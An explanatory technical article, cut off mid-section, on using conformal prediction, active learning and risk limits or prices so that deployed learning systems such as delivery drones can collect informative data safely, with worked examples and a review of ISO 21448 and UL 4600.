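# Conformal prediction and active learning for safe data collection in deployed learning systems

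## Why deployed systems must choose what data to collect, and the basic tools

A learning-enabled system is a machine or program whose actions depend on at least one component trained on data. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robots. Such systems improve when engineers retrain them on what they encounter in use, and two kinds of methods can help engineers do this without accidents. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on past data to build prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of outcomes that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. In active learning, the learner chooses which data to collect or have labelled. Researchers combine the two so that a system can gather useful data while keeping its risk of causing harm below a stated level.

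Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, use a delivery drone as a running example. The drone is imaginary but its parts are ordinary. A learned perception system locates obstacles, a prediction module forecasts what other aircraft and people will do, a planner picks the route, and low-level controllers drive the propellers. Wind and weather change daily, and with a large payload on board their effect on the drone is hard to model in advance. Every flight yields data on exactly this problem, but a small drone has very little storage, and a fleet records far more than anyone can keep or label. (To label a recording is to attach the right answer to it, for instance by marking the power line in an image.)

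Sinha and colleagues reject the obvious way to limit data collection, which is to keep a short rolling buffer and upload it only after an incident. Reliability requirements make failures of the whole drone extremely rare, but its learned components err often and mostly without consequence, so a drone that kept only its crash records would lose nearly every mistake it could learn from. They therefore ask how to select the operational data that will improve the models most for the effort spent, a problem they call efficient data collection. Their answer, in outline, is that the most informative inputs to label are those on which the model is most uncertain.

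In the same paper, Sinha and colleagues give the opposite advice about safety. A robot can often avoid conditions that its training data do not represent. For example, a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres in regions where it has little data. Sinha and colleagues do not point out that the two pieces of advice conflict, but they do, because the most informative flights are those where the drone's model of its own dynamics has the least support. Caution does not remove the risk either, because if the drone collects all its data with a slow, conservative policy (the rule by which a system picks an action in a given situation) and later flies aggressively with the models it learned, those models can become dangerously inaccurate.

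The conflict between safety and collecting informative data is only partial, because uncertain situations are often, but not always, dangerous. A system can therefore be designed to collect some informative data safely. For example, failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species is less likely to cause a collision than failing to detect a nearby tree, but the image of the bird may be more useful for training.

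### Three ways of getting data

How much is at stake depends on how the system comes by its data, and there are three main ways.

The safest form of data collection is to label what the system has already recorded. Once a drone's flight is over, choosing which images to send to an annotator cannot cause a collision. The choice still matters because labelling costs money, because a drone that discards recordings in flight cannot get them back, and because a failure missed in the selection will remain in the next version of the model. Hand-picked data also no longer resemble the data the system will meet, so an error limit computed from them can be false.

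A system can also ask a person instead of acting. Suppose a drone reaches an unfamiliar landing site, hovers, and sends a picture to an operator, who says whether to land. The drone gets a label and avoids a doubtful action, but asking uses the operator's attention, time and battery. Most of the risk is in the cases where the drone doesn't ask, because it then acts on its own prediction. Waiting for an answer must also be safe. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point about fallbacks, the conservative actions a system takes when it cannot trust a learned component. For example, a drone whose perception has failed should land, but not on a busy road.

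Finally, a system can act to reach new situations, as when the drone carries a heavy parcel down a windy street that no drone in the fleet has flown. Collecting data this way is itself hazardous, and the system learns from the flight only after taking the risk. Some data can't be obtained any other way, because there are no archived records of such flights and an operator can't tell from a picture of the street how far the wind will push the drone.

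### Split conformal prediction

Each of these cases requires an estimate of how wrong the model might be. Vladimir Vovk and co-workers developed conformal prediction as a general way to provide one. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and others. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a short recipe. The user first picks a risk tolerance α, here the acceptable rate of misses, and then proceeds as follows.

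1. Fit the model on one part of the data. Set aside the rest, n labelled cases that the model has never seen, as calibration data.
2. Choose a score, a number saying how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction, and compute it for every calibration case. The absolute error is a common choice.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold q.
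4. For a new input, return every candidate outcome whose score would be at most q.

When the score is the absolute error, the last step gives an interval of the prediction plus or minus q. Suppose a model forecasts how many metres the wind will push the drone off its path. The engineers have 19 calibration flights and set α = 0.1. Then (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors. If that error is 0.6 metres, a forecast of 1.5 metres becomes an interval from 0.9 to 2.1 metres.

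The rule uses n+1 because the count includes the new flight. Its error is unknown, but if all orders of the 20 errors (the 19 known ones and the new one) are equally probable, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 20. Ties aside, the interval contains the true outcome exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. At some sample sizes, using n instead of n+1 lowers coverage below 90 per cent. With 20 calibration cases, the corrected rule takes the 19th smallest score and covers the truth 19 times in 21, about 90.5 per cent. Using n would take the 18th smallest (20 × 0.9 = 18) and cover the truth 18 times in 21, about 86 per cent.

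This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors, so the threshold is large and the interval is wide. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are pure random noise. The sets then contain a random sample of the possible answers, large enough to reach the required rate but useless. They also state that, if no scores are tied, coverage (the rate at which the sets contain the truth) exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so with 500 calibration cases and α = 0.1 it lies between 90 and 90.2 per cent.

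If the sample is too small, the rule gives no useful limit. With n = 8 and α = 0.1, it calls for the score at position ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and the interval contains every possible outcome. Eight errors cannot support a 90 per cent limit on a ninth without further assumptions. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for autonomous systems, puts the minimum at (1−α)/α calibration cases. That is 9 for a tolerance of one in ten, 99 for one in a hundred and 999 for one in a thousand. A safety engineer who wants to bound rare errors therefore needs a great deal of labelled data before the method gives a finite threshold.

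### What the guarantee assumes and what it averages over

The argument depends on all orders of the scores being equally probable, a property called exchangeability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool, like cards from a shuffled deck. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, but a deployed machine can still easily violate it. Sinha and colleagues point out that an autonomous vehicle will probably meet only one kind of weather during a trip, whereas its perception model was trained on shuffled images from many trips. If a drone calibrates on frames from a calm morning and then flies on a windy afternoon, the possible orders of its errors are no longer equally probable.

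Deployment data most often differ from training data because of covariate shift or concept shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes. For example, as a drone's actuators slowly degrade, the same command produces a different motion. A system that chooses its own data also causes shifts, even when its environment stays the same.

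Even when exchangeability holds, the 90 per cent is an average, called marginal coverage. It averages over new cases, so a drone may miss more often at night and less often by day and still satisfy it. This matters a great deal when the failures of interest are rare. The 90 per cent also averages over random draws of the calibration set, so an engineer who calibrates once and then flies for a year may have true coverage above or below 90 per cent for that whole year. Assuming continuous scores, Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of coverage for a single fixed calibration set. For n = 19 and α = 0.1, it is a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. Its mean is 0.9, but about one calibration set in twelve gives a true coverage below 80 per cent. With 999 calibration cases, coverage is rarely more than two percentage points from 90 per cent.

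A prediction set can make a machine safer by giving its planner a margin for sensor error. Lindemann and colleagues simulate a robot that must come within 0.6 units of two target locations at set times, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and that knows the targets only through noisy sensors. Their score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and calibration gives a threshold C. The planner must then bring the robot within 0.6 − C of the sensed target locations. If the sensors are off by no more than C, the robot is within 0.6 of the real targets, because the two distances can at worst add up. They repeated the calibration and test 500 times at each of three sample sizes. The sensor errors stayed below C in 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 per cent of the runs with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration cases respectively, which is consistent with 95 per cent given the sampling error of 500 runs.

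In the example, a large C leaves the planner little room, and a C above 0.6 leaves it none. Informative data can make the model more accurate, which lowers C and permits more ambitious plans under the same guarantee. This is the practical reason for a safety-minded operator to want such data.

### Updating the threshold during operation

A threshold fixed before deployment goes stale when conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a way to correct it as the outcomes come in. Their method keeps a working error level, lowers it after every miss and raises it after every hit, and reads the threshold off the past scores at that level. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, simplified the idea by moving the threshold itself:

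q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

Here q(t) is the threshold at step t, err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the prediction set (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and η is a step size in the units of the score. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 metres for the drone's wind forecasts, a miss raises the threshold by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45 metres and a hit lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 metres. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold holds steady when one forecast in ten misses, whatever the cause.

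The proof does not use probability. When the updates are summed over T steps, the intermediate thresholds cancel, so the net change in the threshold equals η times the sum of (err(t) − α). If forecast errors never exceed some bound B, this change is bounded too, because the threshold must fall when it is above B, where no miss is possible, and rise when it is below zero, where every outcome is a miss. Dividing the net change by ηT gives the difference between the observed miss rate and α, which therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani derive that this difference is at most (B + η)/(ηT). With B = 5 metres and η = 0.5, the limit is 11/T. After 100 forecasts the miss rate could be anything from zero to 21 per cent, but after 1,000 it must lie between 8.9 and 11.1 per cent, even if an adversary chose the weather.

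The result holds for any sequence, including those produced by the system's own choices, which basic split conformal prediction does not cover. The update requires feedback after each step on whether the prediction failed, so a drone that discards an outcome or never labels it has no err(t) to use.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the daily volatility of share prices, with α = 0.1 and the 1,250 most recent trading days as reference scores. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a threshold with a fixed error level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, that threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range that independent draws with a 10 per cent miss rate would produce, and the method also did well on the other stocks. Its proven bound is much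 looser. At their step size of 0.005, the bound keeps the average miss rate over T days within 181/T of the target, so it guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 days.

The method is still used, with small changes. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) scales the step to the size of recent scores and adds terms for accumulated misses and predictable trends. *When World Models Lie* (2026) bases its safety analysis on the original update of the error level.

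### The next case and the long run

A 90 per cent guarantee means different things for split conformal prediction and the online update. Under exchangeability, split conformal prediction guarantees that, before the next flight, the chance of the forecast interval failing is at most one in ten. The online update guarantees only that about 90 per cent of intervals are correct over the whole record. A rule that kept returning nine infinitely wide intervals followed by an empty one would meet that long-run target, but none of its intervals would be useful for any flight.

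No real system would use that rule, but the update can come to behave somewhat like it. In the example with B = 5 metres, a threshold that starts near zero can allow up to twelve misses in a row, possibly all within one storm, before it exceeds every possible error. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) report in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, even when the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, a fixed step size makes the probability of covering the next case keep swinging arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, this probability settles at 1−α, provided that the distribution of scores also settles. But a threshold with tiny steps reacts slowly when the weather changes. The usual advice is to compromise, and Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani set the step to a tenth of the highest recent score in most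 of their experiments.

One of those experiments shows how large the gap can be over a short period. American health officials used forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 2020–21 with intervals meant to contain the actual number of deaths 80 per cent of the time. In California, during ten weeks of the winter wave, the intervals missed it eight times. A fuller version of the online method, which also learned from forecast errors in other states, missed three times in the same ten weeks, a large improvement but still short of 80 per cent coverage.

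Without assumptions about the data, a rule can guarantee coverage of the next case only by returning infinite intervals, as the same paper notes. An operator must therefore choose between making an assumption about the data and accepting a guarantee that holds only on average over time. An average guarantee offers little reassurance where a single miss can kill someone, but it may be enough where misses are frequent and do little harm, such as when a drone brakes harder than it needed to.

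### Active learning and the Gaussian process

Conformal prediction estimates how large a model's errors may be, but not which data would reduce them. Active learning chooses that data in a loop. The learner trains on the labelled data it has, scores every candidate with an acquisition function (a rule that rates how useful the point would be), obtains the outcome for the highest-scoring one, adds it to the training data and repeats. The simplest acquisition function, which follows Sinha and colleagues' remark about uncertain inputs, selects the candidate whose prediction has the largest variance.

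For that the model must supply a variance. A common choice is the Gaussian process, a regression model that gives a mean and a variance for its prediction at every input. It treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The user specifies a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together; inputs that are close usually get a high value. With a prior mean of zero and noisy observations y, the prediction at a new input x is

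mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

var(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where K holds the kernel values among the inputs already observed, k(x) holds those between x and each of them, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The second formula starts from the variance before any data and subtracts what the data explain.

Suppose the drone has flown once, with a one-kilogram parcel, and that the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. A 1.2-kilogram parcel has a kernel value of 0.9 with that flight, so its posterior variance is 1 − 0.9²/1.25 = 0.35. A four-kilogram parcel has a kernel value of 0.1, so its posterior variance is 1 − 0.1²/1.25 = 0.99. Acquisition by variance therefore selects the four-kilogram parcel, because the first flight revealed almost nothing about it, whereas following the safety advice would mean flying with the lighter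 one.

The variance formula does not contain y, so for a given kernel and noise level, a planner can compute how much a flight would reduce the variance before anyone makes it. This helps when flights are expensive, but it also means that the variance depends entirely on the user's assumptions. If the kernel makes one and four kilograms nearly alike when the drone handles them differently, the variance will be small and the model will be wrong. Other models have a similar weakness. Sinha and colleagues note that the probabilities from neural-network classifiers are often confidently wrong on inputs unlike the training data.

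Conformal prediction can correct the scale of such a variance without assuming that it is accurate. The user divides each calibration error by the model's standard deviation for that case, takes the threshold q from these scaled errors as before, and predicts the mean plus or minus q standard deviations. If the model's normal distribution were right, q for α = 0.1 would be close to 1.64. If the calibration flights give 2.4 instead, the model's standard deviations are too small by a factor of about 1.5, and the intervals widen to match. Their width still varies with the input, so the model's standard deviations still rank the candidates, while the calibration data set the overall scale. This correction holds for flights like the calibration flights, but an acquisition function tends to select flights unlike them.

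### Uncertainty that data can remove

Large predictive variance can have two causes, and only the first is a reason to collect data. The first is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the model has seen too few similar cases and which more data would reduce. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, where the outcome itself varies from one occasion to the next. More data gives a more precise estimate of this variation but does not reduce it.

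The Gaussian process separates uncertainty about the underlying average push from the variation between gusts. If the drone repeats the one-kilogram flight, the variance of the average push is 0.2 after one flight, 0.024 after ten and 0.0025 after a hundred. Each new flight still meets its own gust, which adds a noise variance of 0.25, so the variance of the next flight's outcome never falls below 0.25.

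If the noise is the same everywhere, ranking candidates by total variance gives the same order as ranking them by removable variance. The rankings can differ when some places are noisier than others. Suppose the drone has flown an alley between tall buildings many times, leaving 0.02 of removable variance and 0.90 of noise, while an untested parcel has 0.50 of removable variance and 0.10 of noise. If the drone ranked them by total variance, it would choose the alley, at 0.92 against 0.60. It would learn almost nothing there, so the total would barely change and it would keep going back. If it ranked them by removable variance alone, it would choose the parcel.

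Estimating the two parts separately is harder than the example suggests, because a single large error looks the same whatever its cause. Repeated observations under the same conditions help, but a fleet may have few of them. The division between the parts also depends on what the system measures. For example, gusts are noise if a drone records only its own position, but adding a wind sensor makes them partly predictable.

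The width of a conformal interval reflects the whole error, so it does not separate error due to missing data from error due to noise. A wide interval may mean that more data is needed, or only that the location is windy. The whole error is the right measure for safety, because a collision is equally bad whether the model lacked data or the wind was unusual. But a system choosing what data to collect must first separate out the noise.

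## Stating the tradeoff between safety risk and the value of data

An operator who wants informative flights but few accidents must turn that wish into a problem a planner can solve. Let V be the expected value of the data that a policy collects, and let R be its risk, the expected loss from violations (actions or outcomes that break a stated safety constraint). If a flight with a violation counts as a loss of 1 and any other flight as 0, R is the probability of a violation per flight. Operators usually state the tradeoff in one of three ways:

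- A risk limit: maximise V subject to R ≤ α.
- A risk price: maximise V − λR, where λ is the amount of value the operator demands for each unit of risk.
- A risk budget: maximise the total value over a whole deployment, while the risks of all its flights add up to no more than a fixed total.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the risk limit and replaces V with a general reward. The loss can be any bounded number, so a collision can count for more than a near miss.

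### Three routes and the price of risk

Suppose a delivery drone can reach a customer over open fields, along a river or between tall buildings in the city. The fields are already well known, so flights there carry no risk and bring data worth only 1 unit. The river route has a risk of 0.01 and a data value of 4, and the city route has a risk of 0.05 and a data value of 10. For now, assume these figures are exact.

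With α = 0.02, the drone can always fly along the river, but this uses only half of the permitted risk. Always flying through the city would exceed the limit. But a policy may be random, and the limit applies to its average risk. If the drone takes the city route with probability p and the river route otherwise, its risk is 0.01 + 0.04p, which reaches 0.02 at p = 0.25. The best policy is therefore a 75:25 mix of river and city, with a value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5. A mix of fields and city with the same risk has a value of only 4.6.

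Replacing a river flight with a city flight adds 6 units of value and 0.04 of risk, or 150 units of value per unit of risk. This ratio is the tradeoff between value and risk that the limit α implies. If the operator relaxed α from 0.02 to 0.03, the best value would rise by 150 × 0.01 = 1.5, from 5.5 to 7.

An operator can also set the price directly. The last four columns give V − λR for each route.

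| Route | Risk | Data value | λ = 100 | λ = 150 | λ = 200 | λ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| River | 0.01 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| City | 0.05 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −10 |

At λ = 200, the river route is the only best choice. The city route is best for any λ below 150, and the fields are best for any λ above 300.

λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For a policy that respects the limit, λ(α − R) is never negative, so V can't exceed V − λR + λα. The highest score in a column plus λα is therefore a ceiling on the value of any permitted policy. With α = 0.02, the ceiling is 7 at λ = 100 and 6 at λ = 200. At λ = 150 it is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5, which equals the value of the best mix. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the lowest ceiling equals the best permitted value in a much broader class of problems, in which each action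 affects later situations. The main condition is that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin.

Even the correct weight on risk, λ, doesn't determine the right policy. At λ = 150 the river, the city and every mix of the two score 2.5, so a planner given only this weight could fly through the city every day, at two and a half times the permitted risk. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves among three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much time as possible in the other. Choosing each move by a coin toss solves the problem, but no fixed weights on the three rewards ensure that the agent learns to meet the requirements.

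One remedy is to penalize only risk above the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this gives the same solution as imposing the limit, provided that the penalty weight is at least as high as the weight implied by the limit. With a weight of 200, penalizing all risk sends the drone along the river, whereas penalizing only risk above 0.02 produces the 75:25 mix. The operator then needs only an upper bound on the implied weight.

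Another remedy is to adjust λ, the weight on risk, during operation. After each flight, the operator adds η(R − 0.02) to λ, where η is a step size and R is the risk of the route flown. A city flight raises λ by 0.03η and a river flight lowers it by 0.01η, so near 150 the drone makes three river flights for each city flight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best value. But the weight may never settle, so the operator can't stop updating it and keep the latest policy. The early flights are also a problem. If η = 1,000 and λ starts at zero, the drone makes five city flights in a row before λ reaches 150. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) warns that methods that adjust such a weight often violate the constraint during training, and so may be unsuitable where safety matters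 then.

A risk budget limits the total risk but not when it is taken. A budget of 2 expected violations over 100 flights allows 75 river flights and 25 city flights, the same proportions as before. The operator could make all the city flights first, then use what the drone learned from them on the 75 river flights. A risk limit of 0.02 on each flight's policy would rule this out, because each city flight would have a risk of 0.05.

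### Measures of the value of data

The example took the data values as given. In practice the operator must choose how to measure them, and the simplest measure is the variance of the model's prediction. As the alley example showed, a drone that chooses where to fly by variance can return to a place where the wind is merely noisy.

Information gain corrects this by measuring the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. Researchers in active learning usually apply it to the model's parameters and call it the BALD score (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). For one observation of a Gaussian process, it equals ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the removable variance and σ² is the noise variance. The much-flown alley, with v = 0.02 and σ² = 0.90, scores 0.01. The untested parcel, with v = 0.50 and σ² = 0.10, scores 0.90.

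A model can still gain a lot of information that doesn't improve the predictions the user needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a Gaussian process whose kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²) and whose noise variance is 1. The user needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but the learner takes M observations at M, 2M and so on up to M². With M = 10, the observations at 10, 20, …, 100 are so far apart that each adds about ½ ln 2 = 0.35 to the information gain, for a total of about 3.5. The kernel between the nearest observation and the nearest input of interest is e⁻⁸¹, so the predictions the user needs hardly change. As M grows, the information gain rises without limit, while the part relevant to those predictions shrinks to zero. Testing a drone only on parcels heavier than any customer sends would have a similar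 effect.

In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, model accuracy fell as BALD chose from larger pools of unlabelled inputs, because larger pools contain more obscure inputs. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) likewise reports that BALD can do worse than choosing inputs at random. This matters for fleets because their recordings form a large, uneven pool.

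Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring the expected reduction in test error instead. To use their score, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), the user specifies a target distribution, which is the mix of inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. EPIG measures how much a new label would reduce the model's uncertainty about the outcome for a random input from that mix. In classification, if the model's probabilities are right, choosing the input with the highest EPIG minimises the expected test error after the new label arrives, measured by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the true answer a low probability. EPIG did better than BALD across a range of datasets and models, most clearly when the pool held many irrelevant inputs.

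Lowering test error does not always make a system safer, because some errors have worse consequences than others. Suppose one batch of images would prevent 500 missed detections of distant birds over the next 10,000 flights, and another would prevent 20 missed detections of power lines. If one missed bird in 100,000 leads to a violation, the bird images would prevent 0.005 violations on average. If one missed power line in 100 does, the power-line images would prevent 0.2. Judged by test error, the bird images are 25 times as valuable, but the power-line images would prevent 40 times as many violations. Sinha and colleagues therefore call for goal-oriented measures of uncertainty, and want engineers to trace how a model's uncertainty affects the decisions of the whole robot.

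The expected reduction in future violations is the measure closest to the safety goal. It is also the hardest to compute, because it requires forecasting how retraining will change the model and how the new model will change the drone's behaviour. Violations may not fall even when the model improves, because the operator may keep α fixed and use the better model to fly faster or closer to buildings. The violation rate can then stay the same, and the benefit of the data is quicker deliveries.

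### How long the improved model will be in use

The number of future violations a flight prevents depends on how many later flights use its data. Suppose a city flight has a 0.05 risk of a violation, and its data would cut the risk on every later flight from 0.0010 to 0.0009. Each later flight then has 0.0001 fewer expected violations, so it takes 500 of them to offset the risk of the city flight. If the engineers replace the drone after 100 flights, they have accepted 0.05 expected violations to prevent 0.01. If a fleet makes 10,000 flights with the improved model, the data from the same city flight prevents one expected violation.

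When V counts prevented violations, both sides of the tradeoff are in the same unit. An operator who cares equally about violations now and later should then set λ = 1, and does not have to decide separately how to weigh data against harm. The hard part is forecasting the improvement and the number of flights that will benefit from it.

This is a reason to spend a risk budget early, because the sooner data are collected, the more flights can benefit from them. But a drone's model is also least accurate in the first week, so the same flight may be more dangerous then. Sinha and colleagues add that further deployments can bring diminishing returns, which is a reason to stop collecting before the budget runs out.

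### Bounding the risk and estimating the value

An operator can have much stronger evidence about the risk of a flight than about the value of its data. With records of 1,000 river flights, the operator can count the violations, and conformal methods can use these records to bound the expected loss of the next flight under the same conditions. No comparable record exists for the value of the next flight's data.

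An acquisition function fills this gap by simulation. To estimate information gain, the model generates possible outcomes from its own predictions, computes how each would change its uncertainty, and averages the reduction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that the result depends crucially on how well the model can simulate future data. The calculation also assumes that the model will update on the outcome by Bayes' rule, which ordinary neural-network training may not follow. If a drone's model is wrong about wind between buildings, that error can also distort its estimate of how much information a city flight would provide.

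Using past gains doesn't solve the problem, because each observation changes the value of the next. In the Gaussian process example, the first flight with a one-kilogram parcel lowers the variance of the average push from 1 to 0.2, a reduction of 0.8. The second lowers it from 0.2 to 0.11, a reduction of 0.09. A conformal threshold set on earlier gains relies on the next gain being exchangeable with them, which it isn't. Engineers can measure a batch's value after collecting it by training the model with and without it and comparing the two versions on held-out flights, but this doesn't tell them the value of data they haven't collected.

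The contrast is weaker for actions the system has never tried. A thousand river flights provide almost no evidence about wind between tall buildings. If no drone has flown the city route, the route's risk of 0.05 is therefore also a model's estimate, without a conformal limit.

### The case for a limit and the case for a price

The best argument for a hard limit follows from this difference in evidence. Suppose the city data are really worth 5 units and the model overestimates them at 10. Under the limit, the drone flies the 75:25 mix, collects 4.25 units where the operator expected 5.5, and keeps its risk at 0.02. Under a price of λ = 100, the same mistake sends it through the city on every flight, at a risk of 0.05. An error about value costs the operator data under a limit, but under a price it can cost someone an injury. (An error about risk defeats both. If the city route's true risk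 were 0.10, the risk of the mix would be 0.0325.)

Prinster and colleagues also argue that a user who wants a risk of at most α does not know which penalty weight will produce it. Finding the weight takes trial and error, which uses up samples that the system is meant to use efficiently. In this setting, some of those trials are dangerous flights.

Safety engineers also tend to think in terms of limits. Koopman (2024), who helped develop the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600, defines a system as acceptable if it meets all its safety constraints and a safety case shows this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

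A price discourages all risk, whereas a limit gives no reason to reduce risk that is already below it. Suppose the city data were worth 4.1 units, barely more than the river data. Under the limit, the drone would still fly the 75:25 mix, doubling its risk from 0.01 to 0.02 for a gain of 0.025 units. At any price above 2.5, it would stay on the river. Limits can also allocate risk inefficiently across a fleet. If one city's drones gain 150 units per unit of risk and another's gain 2.5, shifting some of the allowance to the first city produces more data than giving both the same α, for the same expected number of violations.

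The penalty λ alone does not limit how much risk the drone can take, however. At λ = 100, a route with a risk of 0.5 would beat all three routes if its data had a value of 60 units. The two rules work better together, with the drone maximising V − λR while keeping R at or below α. With α = 0.02 and λ = 200, it flies along the river and uses half the allowed risk. With λ = 100, it flies the mix. This combination seems the most defensible for collecting data, because the cap holds when the value estimate is wrong and the penalty discourages risks that add almost no value.

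### Who sets the risk tolerance

So far the operator has chosen α. The operator also receives the data, while the people under the flight path bear much of the risk. An operator that weighs only its own gains and losses will want a higher α than those people would accept. They may benefit later if the data make the drones safer, but the benefit may instead go to customers in another city.

An average limit does not account for how the risk is distributed. In the 75:25 mix, the city flights contribute 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 of the total risk of 0.02, so people along the city route bear over 60 per cent of it and people near the fields bear none. A regulator could require that no single flight exceed 0.02, which would rule out the city route and leave the river route as the best choice. It could instead cap the risk any one street bears over a year. Operators have a reason to prefer the average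 limit because it is easier to satisfy and yields more data, but bystanders have a reason to ask for one of the others.

A guarantee on the average failure rate still allows many failures to happen at once. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), whose test case is a system that alerts drivers to danger, suggests insurance for this possibility. If premiums follow the risk, insurance also gives the risk a price that the operator doesn't set. Insurance is only a partial answer, because it can compensate an injured bystander but doesn't prevent the injury.

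An operator who relaxes α after seeing the calibration results, because a little more risk would yield much more data, loses the usual guarantee. The choice now depends on the same errors that set the threshold, and may favour a level at which those errors happened to be low. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) offers guarantees that still hold after such a choice, but the actual risk may then lie well below α, which means less data for the same stated tolerance. Where bystanders bear the risk, fixing α in advance also lets an outside body review it before anyone knows how much the operator stands to gain from it.

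### Residual risk and field data in two vehicle standards

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is one of two standards for automated road vehicles that deal with residual risk, the risk that remains after engineers have taken safety measures. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a perception system misreading its surroundings. According to the standard, these hazards are particularly relevant to functions that use machine learning. The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

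ISO 21448 calls for an acceptance criterion, which specifies when the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. Its examples include a rate of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, and making the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which engineers usually take to mean reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The accident rate sets a limit on risk, while the practicability test puts something like a price on it. A separate validation target specifies the evidence needed to show that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as Y hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour. The definitions don't give values for X and Y. They refer to society's moral standards, but specifying the criteria is part of the development process, so the choice of a number seems to start with the developer.

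The limit α also applies to violations, not accidents. If a violation means passing too close to an obstacle, and one violation in 1,000 leads to an accident, then α = 0.02 per flight corresponds to a limit of one accident in 50,000 flights. Someone has to estimate the ratio of violations to accidents before a conformal limit on violations can support a claim about accidents.

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety case. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated on publishing the first edition that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable risk levels, and that it does not cover road testing or the ethics of releasing a product. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as necessary for an acceptable safety case but says they may not be sufficient. A developer who follows UL 4600 therefore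 still has to find a value of α elsewhere and defend it.

Both standards include data from vehicles in use. ISO added a clause on the operation phase in 2022 and gives monitoring incidents in the field as an example. Monitoring that recorded only incidents would have the weakness that Sinha and colleagues found in crash-only records. UL 4600 does more to catch errors that cause no incident. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that the standard's indicators include both collisions and early signs, such as the number of pedestrians that a single sensor failed to detect.

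Under these provisions, field data serve mainly to check whether a vehicle is as safe as its developer claimed and to help correct it if it is not. Neither ISO's definitions nor UL's statement of scope gives data a value that could offset extra risk. That may change for ISO, which had a new edition of 21448 at the working-draft stage in July 2026. For now, a company that sends a vehicle into difficult conditions to learn from them has to justify the added risk in its own safety argument.

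## How active data collection breaks a conformal guarantee, and how weighting repairs it

A drone operator can compute a correct conformal threshold from past flights and then invalidate it by changing where the drone flies. Suppose 90 per cent of the calibration flights crossed open country (region A), where the wind forecast was never off by more than 1 metre, and the other 10 per cent passed between tall buildings (region B), where the error always exceeded 1 metre. With plenty of calibration data, the 90 per cent threshold is about 1 metre. It covers every flight in A and none in B, so coverage is 90 per cent as long as the mix of flights stays the same.

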